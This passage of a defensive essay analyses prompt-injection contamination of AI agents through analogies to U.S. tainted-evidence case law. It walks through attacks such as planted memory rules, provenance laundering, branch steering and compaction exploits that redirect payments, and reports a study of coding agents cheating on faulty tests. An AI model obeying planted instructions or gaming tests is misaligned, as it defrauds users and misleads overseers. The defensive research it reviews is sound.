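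*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests how planted rules behave across sessions. Its 288 cases are built from 24 attack templates in 12 settings such as email, finance and code repositories. In 192 cases, the planted rule is in material that the agent reads while working. In one example, an expense record names a travel company as the recipient of a reimbursement, and an imported note tells the agent to name the attacker's company instead in future summaries. If the agent saves this rule to memory, the researchers remove the note, start a new session and ask for a routine summary without mentioning the rule or the attacker's company.

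They tested two agent systems, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an agent had saved a rule from material it read, the rule redirected its later decision in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the combination. In about 56% of cases, averaged across the combinations, the agent followed the rule, finished the task properly and did nothing that looked odd. A monitor that checked only for erratic behaviour would have missed these cases.

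The set-up made it easy for a rule to get into memory, because the first task asked the agent to adopt the conventions it found. The figures are therefore better evidence of what a saved rule does than of how often agents save one. The agents produced only documents and decisions, and no money moved. Still, the example closely resembles the rent payment a month later, and removing the original note did not solve the problem.

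A separate test varied the number of sessions between exposure and the later task. Claude Code read a planted rule to put a particular option first in future rankings. The researchers copied its memory immediately afterward, after two unrelated work sessions, and after four, and gave it the same ranking task each time. With GPT-5, the agent followed the rule in 42 of 120 cases immediately, 39 after two sessions and 36 after four. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the counts were 30, 27 and 24.

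The decline was uneven. With each model, in nine cases the agent followed the rule at first but not after four sessions, and in three it followed the rule only after four sessions. In those three, the rule had been in memory since the exposure, but the agent had not applied it the first time. Each case ran only once at each distance, so some of this may be chance. Some of the decline probably happened because saved rules disappeared from memory, eight with each model over the four sessions.

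Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, studied a shorter timescale, the turns of one conversation, using three small and now old models: Qwen2.5-coder with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini. Wang planted four kinds of content at turn 0: a false fact, a preference (such as always recommending Python), a persona or writing style, and an instruction that overrode a policy. Unrelated turns followed, with checks up to turn 20. Each combination ran five times with differently worded tasks. The table shows how many of the five runs had the planted behaviour at turns 0 and 20.

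| Planted content | Qwen2.5-coder 3B | Qwen2.5-coder 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 0 → 5 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 |
| Preference | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Persona | 5 → 0 | 5 → 0 | 3 → 5 |
| Instruction | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 |

The persona wore off on the two Qwen models, but no other contamination faded, including the preferences. In three of the twelve combinations, the behaviour was absent at turn 0 but present in every run by turn 20, so an operator who tested the agent right after exposure would have cleared the agent.

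With only five runs, even a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate below 60%. Wang also put text in the system prompt, where developers give a model its standing instructions, and such text may influence a model more than an email would. Results were similarly mixed in a ten-turn test on another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The preference and the instruction lasted in all ten runs, the persona fell from nine runs to one, and the model rejected the false fact throughout.

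Wang suggests that a model can sometimes correct a false fact because its training contradicts that fact, but that nothing in its training contradicts a planted preference. A false account number for a landlord is like a planted preference in this respect. Nothing in the model's training would indicate that the number is wrong, so there is little reason to expect the model's belief in it to fade.

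These results give little support for a waiting period. If the agent were trusted again after twenty steps or four sessions, an attacker who knew this could delay the attack until then. The attacker might not need to know the length of the waiting period, since a note about rent has no effect until the rent is due, which may be after the period ends.

### Summarising and saving to memory

Summaries and saved notes are the most common steps between an exposure and a later action. A summary may seem to remove the contamination because it usually drops the attacker's wording, including any obvious command.

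But writing content to memory can also drop its source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens. A web page recommends a workflow for future tasks, and the model that writes the agent's memory records that the user follows that workflow. When the agent retrieves the note in a later task, the recommendation looks like the user's own habit and so has gained authority, although nobody with authority approved it.

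In one test, the researchers adapted 96 attacks from AgentDojo and had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, write the memories. The attack succeeded in all 96 cases when the agent kept the raw text, but in only 8 when it kept a summary. This low success rate did not mean that the memories were safe, because 95 of the 96 summaries presented the outside text as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar. When a larger model from the same family wrote the memories, the attack succeeded in about half the cases.

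A filter that checked the saved text for prompt injections did not change how often the attack succeeded with the larger model, probably because the summaries no longer looked like injections. Having the small model mention the source in its notes did not help either, and the attack succeeded in 21 of the 96 cases, up from 8. Similarly, in *Brown*, the confession was still a product of the illegal arrest even though the police had given the proper warnings.

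Most of these tests used small open models and a prompt that asked for helpful memories without asking the model to track sources. A better prompt or a stronger model may do better, though size alone did not help. Every attack succeeded in a further set of cases that used memories from a 70-billion-parameter model.

The researchers' remedy is a rule that rewriting may never increase authority:

$$\operatorname{auth}(q, m) \preceq \min \{\operatorname{auth}(o) : o \in \operatorname{supp}(q)\}$$

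Here $q$ is a claim in the memory $m$, such as an account number, and $\operatorname{supp}(q)$ is the set of observations that support it. Authority ranges from unknown and external sources, through the user's history, to the user's explicit confirmation and the system itself. The platform records these levels separately from the text, so the model cannot change them. Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the authority of the relevant memories with the risk of the action. A lookup requires only an external source, but a payment or a password change requires the user's confirmation for that specific action and target.

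This check stopped every attack in the tests when the records were intact. The result is limited because none of those attacks had the confirmation that the check requires. When the researchers forged 10% of the confirmations, attacks succeeded about 9% of the time. The system also offers no guarantee if an attacker persuades the user to confirm the wrong thing.

This rule of attenuation is close to the one in *Wong Sun*. A free act by the right person can end the taint, but rewording and the passage of time do not. In the rent example, the agent would have to wait for the user to confirm account B before making the payment a month later, however natural the memory entry looked.

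Handing work from one agent to another did not dilute contamination either. Wang built a chain of four agents, all running GPT-4o-mini in separate contexts, and gave the fourth the job of validating the others' work. Wang planted content only in the first agent. In 100 runs, the first agent's output was contaminated 40 times, the second's 47, the third's 72 and the fourth's 75.

### Rejecting the text but leaving it in view

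An explicit rejection is more promising, because someone has looked at the text and ruled against it. The best evidence comes from experiments on coding agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), though these involved cheating by teammates rather than instructions planted by outsiders. Each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agents' instructions forbade cheating on the tests. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed. A shared record showed each agent what its teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

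In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid then added an AI reviewer, which approved 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents (34%) cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance.

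Rejecting the entry helped, but it did not fully undo the effect of the exposure. One likely reason is that the rejected entry still contained working code for passing the faulty test. A filter that marks an email as suspicious but leaves it in the context has the same weakness, because the agent can still use account B's number.

The comparison is limited because cheating was the only way for these agents to pass the test, whereas paying account B does nothing for the user's task. A rejected note may therefore influence an agent less than a rejected cheat does. Models also differ, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

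Warnings from honest teammates worked better, but their effect depended on what the system had already approved. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed that it had been accepted. By analogy, a warning about account B may be less effective once the agent's records show a successful payment to it.

Handing the work to a new agent reduced contamination more than any verdict did. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. So these notes passed on little of the influence, whereas the saved memories in *MemHarmBench* did pass it on. This is probably because a trick for passing one faulty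 test is of little use on the next problem, while a rule about future expense summaries keeps applying. A handover stops contamination only if the notes leave out the content that caused it.

Asking the agent to check itself is less reliable, because the check runs in the same context as the planted text. Wang tried this on four models. Contamination fell from 100% to 55% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, stayed at 75% on GPT-4o-mini and rose from 70% to 80% on Claude Sonnet 4. The rise is two runs out of twenty and may be chance, but the result gives little reason to trust the method. In a different set of eight models, a check in a separate, clean context reduced contamination in every model, by 20% to 79%.

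### Restoring privileges after a run of safe steps

Some defences already contain something like an attenuation rule. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes tools away from an agent after an attack and gradually gives them back. It sorts tools into five tiers: reading, writing, executing code, using the network, and destructive operations. When its checks attribute a tool call to an injection, the system blocks the call, restores an earlier saved state and raises the restriction level by one. Level 1 removes the destructive tools, level 2 also removes the network tools, and level 4 leaves only reading.

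After a set number of consecutive safe actions, for instance five, the level drops by one. At that rate, an agent at level 4 would regain all its tools after 20 safe actions. The system also relaxes its checks when it restores tools, so the agent is watched less closely just as it becomes more capable. The aim is reasonable, since one detected attack should not cripple an agent permanently.

The rule assumes that safe actions are evidence that the contamination has gone. How good this evidence is depends on what a contaminated agent would do. Suppose that a clean agent always acts safely, and that a contaminated one acts safely with probability $q$ at each step, independently of the other steps. If the odds of contamination are $o_0$ at the start, then after $n$ safe steps they are

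$$o_n = o_0\, q^n$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being contaminated, and $q$ is the probability that a contaminated agent takes a safe step. Five safe steps reduce the chance of contamination to about 3% if $q$ is 0.5, but only to about 47% if $q$ is 0.98. An agent that has read a false note about the rent may do nothing wrong until the rent is due, so $q$ is close to 1 until then and the operator learns almost nothing from the safe steps.

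The restrictions further weaken the evidence. An agent without network tools may be unable to send money or email, so five safe actions show only that it behaved well with tools the attacker had no use for. The rule also depends on the checks detecting unsafe actions, and a payment to account B looks much like any other rent payment.

Lin and colleagues tested the system on 200 tasks from a safety benchmark. For a simple agent running DeepSeek-V3.2 in its non-thinking mode, the share of successful attacks fell from 49.2% to 26.4%. This result covers all the system's defences together, so it does not show whether the recovery rule is safe. The simple agent could also take at most five steps per task, so with a window of five it could not have regained a level within the same task. False conversation history was among the hardest attacks to stop. In an agent that kept a store of learned skills,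 about 56% of the runs with this attack were still unsafe. The researchers left attackers who adapt to the system or return over several sessions for future work.

A better trigger for restoring the payment tool would be an event that addresses the contamination itself, such as the user confirming the landlord's account number.

### The calendar invitation, twenty steps later

The factors from *Brown* weigh against the calendar invitation in the rent example. Twenty steps may take an agent only a few minutes. The only intervening events were more steps in the same run, with the planted note still in the context. Whoever planted the note also did it deliberately. A judge who applied the factors mechanically would exclude the invitation, just as the strict rule does.

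This seems too harsh under the question behind *Wong Sun*, because the invitation does not appear to exploit anything in the note. In *MemHarmBench*, the relation between the planted rule and the later task affected the attack's success much more than the gap between them did. With OpenClaw and GPT-5, the rule succeeded in 54 of 120 cases when it promoted an option relevant to the later ranking task, 24 when the option was less relevant to what the user had asked for, and 6 when the rule asked for an unrelated summary in place of the ranking. The corresponding figures for Claude Code were 42, 18 and 3. By comparison, four intervening sessions reduced the number of successful attacks by a net six out of 120.

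These counts show only how often the attacker's rule worked, and the note could still affect unrelated work in smaller ways. But they support judging the invitation by its contents instead of by the number of steps since exposure. If the user asked for a meeting with two colleagues, and the invitation goes only to them with the agenda the user wrote, the operator can let it through. Because an invitation can leak information, an extra attendee at an unfamiliar address would be a reason to hold it, and so would a description that quotes the inbox.

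This check cannot rule out that the note influenced, say, the hour the agent chose. That risk is acceptable for an invitation, which is easy to undo. The rent payment a month later is much further from the exposure, but the operator should still stop it because the account number came from the note.

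## When does a later action rest on a source the contamination never touched?

Attenuation applies when a link exists but may be too weak to matter. The independent source doctrine covers evidence that also came from a source the violation did not affect. In the rent example, the user typed account A before the agent searched the inbox, so the payment to A seems to have an independent source, even though the agent made it with the planted note in its context. This is hard to prove because the same model read both the user's message and the note. Courts face a similar problem when officers search a building illegally and then return with a warrant.

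### Coming back with a warrant

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Segura et al. v. United States* (1984), a drug task force had been watching Andres Segura and Luz Marina Colon for weeks when a man under arrest told agents that he had bought cocaine from Segura. A prosecutor warned the agents that they probably couldn't get a search warrant until the next day. That night they arrested Segura in the lobby of his building, took him upstairs and entered his apartment without permission. They saw a scale and other drug equipment, and two of them stayed until the warrant came, about 19 hours after the entry. Agents then searched the apartment under the warrant and found almost three pounds of cocaine, more than $50,000 in cash and records of drug sales.

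The lower courts excluded what the agents had seen on the first night, and the government did not contest that. The Supreme Court had to rule only on what the agents first found the next day, and it admitted this evidence by five votes to four. All the information supporting the warrant came from sources unconnected with the entry, and the agents had it before they went in. The dissenters argued that the agents' presence still mattered, since Colon or her friends might otherwise have removed the drugs. The majority dismissed this as speculation.

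*Murray v. United States* (1988) was harder, because the government wanted to use evidence that agents had already seen during an illegal entry. Federal agents watched Michael Murray and James Carter drive a truck and a camper into a warehouse in South Boston and out again. They later seized both vehicles lawfully and found marijuana in them. Several agents then forced their way into the warehouse, saw many burlap-wrapped bales, and left without touching them. They applied for a warrant without mentioning the entry or what they had seen. They got the warrant about eight hours after the entry, went back in, and seized 270 bales of marijuana.

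The U.S. Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the doctrine could cover even the bales. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that the agents had learned of the marijuana twice, and that the second time counted if it did not result from the first. The search under the warrant would not be independent in either of two situations:

- What the agents saw during the illegal entry prompted their decision to seek the warrant.
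- Information from the entry reached the magistrate and affected the decision to issue the warrant.

The Court then sent the case back because the trial judge had not explicitly found that the agents would have sought a warrant if they had never gone in. The judge had found that they kept the entry and their observations out of the warrant application. The appeals court was certain that the entry had made no difference, but the trial court had to make that finding.

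Justice Marshall's dissent argued that the officers controlled both points, since they could easily leave the illegal search out of the warrant application and then testify that they had always meant to get a warrant. A defendant could only reply that the testimony should not be believed. In this case, the agents had not started an application, or even discussed one, before they broke in. Marshall wanted independence to rest on "demonstrated historical facts" that a court could check. The clearest case, in his view, was a separate investigation shielded from the results of the illegal search. The majority answered that a trial court need not accept the officers' word when the facts made it implausible.

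### The two conditions as questions about an agent

No court has applied *Murray* to software, but its conditions translate fairly directly:

1. Did the untrusted input prompt the decision to act?
2. Did it reach whatever approved the action?

The approver may be the user, a fixed policy, or another model that reviews each tool call. An agent can pass one question and fail the other. Suppose the planted note leads an agent to propose a second rent payment, and the agent asks the user only whether it may "pay the rent". The user never sees the note, but the note prompted the request. The trial court in *Murray* still had to rule out this kind of prompting.

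For an ordinary agent, nobody can answer the first question reliably. The model chose its action with the note in its context, and any output claiming it would have paid account A anyway is even weaker evidence than the officers' testimony. (Compelled-testimony cases raise the separate problem of whether someone who has taken in tainted material can set it aside.) Marshall's standard therefore seems a better guide for agents than the majority's. It is also easier to meet in software than in police work, because a designer can have the decision made before the exposure, as CaMeL does, or keep the untrusted text away from the approver, as a design called the witnessed-request gate does.

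### Writing the plan before reading the email

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in 2025. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on his own earlier proposal to divide an agent between two models:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but no emails or web pages. It writes the whole plan in advance, as a program in a restricted form of Python.
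2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. As in Fides, an isolated model without tools, here called the quarantined model, reads any email the plan depends on, and its answer goes into a variable that the planner never sees.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. It can allow the call, block it or ask the user.

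The main difference is that the planner in Fides chooses one action at a time. With CaMeL, the plan for the rent example might look like this:

```
pay(account="A", purpose="rent")
emails = search_inbox("plumber recommendation")
plumber = ask_quarantined("Find the plumber and deposit account", emails)
book(plumber.name)
pay(account=plumber.account, purpose="deposit")
```

The privileged model wrote the first line before the search ran, using a number the user had typed. The log records that order, so anyone can check the payment's independence, as Marshall wanted. No line pays the rent to account B, and the note cannot add one. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only change the value of a variable. This can still do harm, because the quarantined model might return account B as the plumber's account, and the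 deposit would go to the thief. The policy check exists for such cases and could hold the deposit until the user confirmed the account number.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls CaMeL's basic guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only make tool calls that follow a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. But a plan can have branches, and untrusted data may determine which one the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) calls the resulting attack branch steering and tests it on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Plans for browsing the web usually include a step that closes cookie notices, so the researchers hid a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The agent clicked on it and ended up on the attacker's site. The plan included the click, but the agent made it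 because of what the attacker showed it, so a branch of this kind fails the first question even though the planner wrote it before the exposure.

A fixed plan also gives little protection if the model that reads the email can make its own tool calls. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, analyses agents whose model may add a call to the plan after reading a planted instruction. The paper proves that removing every tool such a call could use, no later than the first untrusted read, prevents the call from leaking private data. If the agent loses its email tool only after reading the email and then a secret, an added call can send the secret out before the tool is removed.

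Dongol also compares approving one use of the email tool with approving an exact message. If the user approves one use, a planted instruction can make the agent use up that approval on a different message before it sends the real one. If the user approves the exact message, the monitor blocks any other. The proofs cover leaks, not misdirected payments, but the same reasoning applies to both, so an independent approval of the rent payment has to specify the account.

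### What a fixed plan costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four specialists. Running the agents under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before it has seen any, so the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool. This is a modest, one-time job for a developer. Somebody also has to write the security policies and keep them up to date, and Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this well.

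Work on a screen is harder to plan. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's plans for the simulated office and banking tasks in AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. Their own plans for screen tasks averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches, because the planner had to prepare for every pop-up and failed click. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation, it solved 28% under a fixed plan when given one attempt and 57% when given five. Token use was less of a problem, as their agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one, compared with 29.6 times for a version built on Fides, which consults the planner again at every step.

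Some tasks, such as working through a to-do list in a shared file, cannot be planned in advance because the planner cannot read the file that contains the steps.

The guarantee can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first agent fetched the data and the coordinator had it summarised without either agent's planner seeing the text. But the coordinator then put the summary into its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The third agent's planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

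The researchers call this boundary laundering. They address it by sending instructions and data through separate channels, so that the receiving planner sees only the instructions. In a test with 949 attack cases per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the separate channels. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering.

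### When a summary takes the user's place

A single agent can make the same mistake when it shortens its own history. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies authorizers, programs that decide what an agent may do based on the user's request. In Progent, its main example, a model called the policy generator reads the request and lists the tools the agent may use, with limits on their arguments. Ordinary software then enforces the list. The policy generator is in roughly the magistrate's position because it relies on the request it is given.

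Progent treats the latest user message as the request. It normally writes one policy per session, but this works poorly when a user asks for several things. In a test without attacks, agents completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions under a policy fixed at the first request, and in 41 of 60 when Progent wrote a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues used a new policy for each request.

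When a long session fills the model's context, the software that runs the agent compacts it. A model summarises the earlier turns, and the agent continues from the summary. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a user message, which is where an authorizer like Progent looks for the user's own words.

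Suppose a user asks how much they spent in March. The agent reads a transaction containing a planted instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent blocks the transfer because the question doesn't call for any payment. Compaction then summarizes the session and lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Although every component works as designed, the policy generator uses this summary to write a new policy that permits exactly one transfer, to the attacker's account.

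To check that the position of the summary was responsible, the researchers placed the same summaries elsewhere. In banking tasks, the new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 cases when the summary was in the user's place, and in none of 28 cases when it appeared as a tool result.

Newer models write safer summaries, but only against some attacks. When the attacker planted an instruction, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 flagged it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number or address. They rarely flagged an account number that the attacker wrote as ordinary data.

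One test closely resembles the rent example. The user gives the landlord's account and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which lists a different account but contains no instruction. After a compaction, the user asks the agent to pay this month's rent. The table shows how often the resulting policy allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

| Policy generator | Policy written from the summary | Policy written from the user's own words |
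|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 290 of 320 (91%) | 0 of 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 189 of 320 (59%) | 0 of 80 |

With GPT-5.5, the policies written from the user's own words also allowed the payment to the correct account every time, so their safety did not come from refusing everything. When an agent running GPT-5.4-mini then acted under some of the policies written from summaries, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

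Leaving the account number out of the summary, much as the agents in *Murray* left the bales out of their application, does not solve the problem. Fei and colleagues examined 410 banking policies written from summaries that omitted the attacker's account. None of the policies named the account, but 78 would still have allowed the transfer, in many cases because they permitted a payment without specifying the recipient. Under such policies, an agent completed the attack in 26 of 80 runs, after rereading the planted text and finding the account number there.

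CaMeL did better because it attaches authority to individual values instead of taking it from the request. It still completed the attacker's action in 3 of 36 banking runs after a compaction, but in none when the researchers removed the planted text from the summary. A plan written before the agent reads any email is independent only if the request behind it came from the user.

### Why a better reader would not be enough

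It might seem that a sufficiently good model could learn to spot the forged notice. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on this. Consider a record that names an account, such as a notice from a landlord. Let $P_L$ be the probability distribution of everything the authorizer reads when a legitimate source wrote the record, and $P_A$ the distribution when the attacker wrote it. Let $p_L$ and $p_A$ be the chances, in each case, that the authorizer allows a payment to the account in the record. If the authorizer sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote which part, then

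$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

The bound holds because the authorizer's chance of allowing the payment depends only on the text $t$, whoever wrote it. If $g(t)$ is this chance, then $p_L$ is the average of $g$ under $P_L$, and $p_A$ is its average under $P_A$. Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, $p_L$ and $p_A$ cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between $P_L$ and $P_A$. The bound is also tight, because an authorizer that allowed the payment exactly when the text was more likely under $P_L$ than under $P_A$ would reach it. Such an authorizer would have to know both distributions.

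Suppose the distance between genuine and forged rent notices is 0.1. An authorizer that honours 90% of the genuine notices must then accept at least 80% of the forged ones. If the attacker imitates a real notice perfectly, the distance is zero, and the authorizer accepts forgeries as often as genuine notices. It can refuse both, but then it ignores landlords who really have changed banks.

The theorem helps explain the uneven results for newer models. Legitimate documents seldom contain instructions for an AI agent to transfer money, so a planted instruction stands out. But a rent notice with the wrong account number looks like any other rent notice, so neither better prompts nor larger models can identify it as false from the text alone. Reliable information about who wrote the notice would help.

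### Letting the authorizer see only the user's words

The witnessed-request gate, which Fei and colleagues propose, supplies this information for the user's messages. The agent still reads the summary, but the policy generator does not:

1. When a user message arrives, the software attaches a witness. This is a short code computed from the message, its position in the session and a secret key, and nobody without the key can produce a valid one for a different message. The operator can also have the software witness the output of particular trusted tools.
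2. At a compaction, a trusted program copies the witnessed messages word for word and adds a further code that covers the whole list in order. A model may summarise everything else for the agent.
3. Before the policy generator runs, the gate checks every code, the order of the messages and whether any are missing. If a check fails, the resulting policy permits nothing.

The witnesses stop an attacker from forging a user message, the check on order stops an attacker from replaying an old request, and the check for missing messages stops an attacker from hiding one in which the user cancelled a payment. An attacker who tampers with the records can still stop the agent from working, but cannot change what the policy generator reads. The checks are a strong answer to the second *Murray* question because they do not depend on anyone's account of what the approver saw.

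Fei and colleagues tested the gate on 40 attacked AgentDojo runs. Without the gate, when the agent received the summary as a user message, 7 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 9 of the user's tasks. With the gate, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 13 tasks, or 19 if it received the summary as a tool result. Moving the summary to a tool result without the gate also stopped every attack and left 18 tasks completed, so this test alone does not show that the gate is needed. The rent test is the evidence for the gate. With the summary moved, Progent receives only the latest request, to pay this month's rent, and the policy written from that request never restricted the recipient. The gate also passes Progent the earlier message in which the user gave the account.

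When the agent worked from the user's messages alone, without a summary, it completed 26 tasks, close to the 27 it completed without compaction, but one attack got past the gate. In every case where a policy from the gate would still have allowed an attack, the user's request had not specified the recipient. The gate can't protect a value that the user leaves to a document, such as the plumber's account number, unless someone authenticates the document's source.

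These are small samples, and zero successes in 40 runs is compatible with a true rate of several percent. The agent in these runs was GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and no product uses the gate yet. The evidence for the gate's checks is stronger. The researchers tried 608 times to get forged, replayed or reordered messages past them, or to hide a genuine one, and failed every time. The checks took less than half a millisecond per request.

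OpenAI has made a simpler change to Codex. Since 15 October 2026, Codex's built-in reviewer has attributed compaction summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues edited saved summaries to say that the user wanted to pay the attacker. The reviewer approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases before the change and in none afterwards. Fei and colleagues' own version of such a filter gave the policy generator the same text as the gate while everything stayed inside one running program. It failed when the records passed through a file that the agent could edit, because a planted instruction could then make the agent insert an old or altered user message.

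### Account A and account B

The payment to account A passes on both questions. The user ordered it and typed the account number before the agent opened the inbox, much as the officers in *Segura* had their evidence before they entered the apartment. CaMeL would write the payment into the plan before the inbox search, and the gate would give the policy generator the message that names account A. Even for an agent with neither design, a monitor can compare the payment with the user's original message without asking the model why it paid. If they match, the operator should let the payment through, even though the agent had already read the note.

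But each part of the payment needs its own clean source. If the note said that the rent had gone up and the agent sent the higher amount to account A, the amount would come from the note, even though the payee would not. The user in the example gave no amount, so the monitor would need to take it from something that predates the note, such as last month's payment. A second payment to account A after a fake reminder would also fail, because only the reminder prompted it.

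The payment to account B fails on both questions. The note prompted the change of account, and the user's message doesn't support it. The agent's reasoning, a summary and a memory entry might all list account B as the landlord's, but like the photographs in *Silverthorne*, they are copies, all made from the note, so their agreement adds no evidence. An approval based on any of them wouldn't support the payment either.

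The note may still be true, but even if the landlord had changed banks, the payment to account B would fail the test in the same way until the agent got the number from another source. Under *Murray*, officers may use a fact they first learned improperly if they later learn it properly. The user could phone the landlord on a number they already had, not one from the note, and give the agent the account number the landlord confirmed. Strictly speaking, the note prompted the call, so the first condition in *Murray* would still be a problem. Attenuation is the better ground for trusting account B after the call, which counts as the intervening event.

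## Can an agent that has read contaminated text set it aside?

The payment to account A was easy to clear because the user had typed the number before the agent opened the inbox. Many actions have no such record. If the letting agency recommended two plumbers, the agent would choose between them with the planted note in its context, and the operator might ask whether the note had affected the choice. Courts face this problem when a witness has read or heard testimony that the prosecution may not use.

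### Witnesses who have heard too much

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves. The government can still compel their testimony if it grants them immunity, which usually means that prosecutors may not use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against them. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), witnesses who had refused to answer a grand jury's questions argued that this protection was too weak, because nobody could detect all the subtle ways their answers might help a prosecutor. The Supreme Court held, five to two, that the protection was sufficient, but that prosecutors who later charge such a witness must prove that their evidence comes from a legitimate source "wholly independent" of the compelled testimony.

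The trial of Oliver North, a former member of the National Security Council staff, tested this rule. In July 1987, North testified to Congress under immunity for six days about secret arms sales to Iran. The hearings were broadcast live on national television. The prosecutors avoided the broadcasts, but many of their witnesses did not. A jury convicted North on three counts. The trial judge accepted that the broadcasts had refreshed witnesses' memories, but saw no improper use of North's testimony as long as the witnesses told the truth.

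In *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set aside all three of North's convictions. It held that witnesses who use a defendant's compelled testimony to refresh their memories, focus their thoughts or change their accounts are using it against the defendant, even if what they say is true. It gave the example of a witness who has forgotten certain events, listens to the defendant's compelled testimony and then describes the events in court. The trial judge had to find out whether the witnesses' own memories could be separated from what they had learned from North's testimony. If not, the prosecution might have to end.

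The prosecutor asked for a rehearing, arguing that keeping his own staff away from the testimony was enough. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the harm to a defendant is the same however a witness came to hear the testimony. The judges expected that some witnesses would be unable to say how much the exposure had affected them, and held that this uncertainty would count against the prosecution. They accepted that a witness who had seen only a newspaper headline might be unaffected.

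The Second Circuit's *United States v. Allen* (2017) concerned a witness who denied that reading the defendants' compelled testimony had affected him. The defendants, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, had worked for the Dutch bank Rabobank in London. A British regulator compelled them to testify about the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, and later disclosed their testimony to Paul Robson, a former colleague. Robson annotated it, took several pages of notes, and then became an important witness against them in New York.

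At a hearing on the taint, Robson answered "no" when prosecutors asked whether the transcripts had informed his testimony in any way. But he agreed that his trial testimony was very different from the account he had given the regulator before reading them. He told the jury about an altercation at the bank that he had not mentioned to the regulator, and it was unclear whether he had seen it or only read about it. He also said that he had learned no new facts from the transcripts, then admitted that he had learned from them about conversations he was not part of.

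The court reversed both convictions and dismissed the indictment. A witness's "bare, generalized denial" of being influenced can never meet the prosecution's burden when the witness's account has materially changed after substantial exposure. The judges wrote that the best evidence is that the testimony matches what the witness said before the exposure. They did not decide whether the prosecution must also rule out influence that leaves no trace, such as a sharper memory.

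But excluding everything an exposed witness says can go too far. In September 2007, guards from the security company Blackwater were involved in a shooting in Baghdad that left 14 Iraqi civilians dead. The guards gave the State Department statements that the courts treated as compelled, and news organisations published parts of them. Other guards read these reports before testifying to a grand jury. The trial judge excluded those guards' testimony entirely and dismissed the indictment. In *United States of America v. Paul Alvin Slough, et al*, Judge Williams (2011), writing for the D.C. Circuit, reversed the dismissal for four of the five defendants because the trial judge had treated the testimony as "single lumps".

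Under that decision, the trial judge has to go through the evidence line by line if necessary. Details that do not overlap with the compelled statements are presumably clean, unless the defendant has other evidence that the statements prompted them. A tainted source does not automatically rule out a detail that could also have come from an untainted one.

### Examining an exposed agent

These cases suggest, by analogy, how an operator might examine an exposed agent. Suppose that before searching the inbox the agent wrote a plan to pay the rent to account A on the first of the month, and after the search it proposes to pay account B on the same date. The new payee matches the planted note, so the change is evidence of contamination, as it was with Robson. A monitor that checked each part of the payment separately could keep the date and restore the original payee, so the rent would still arrive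 on time.

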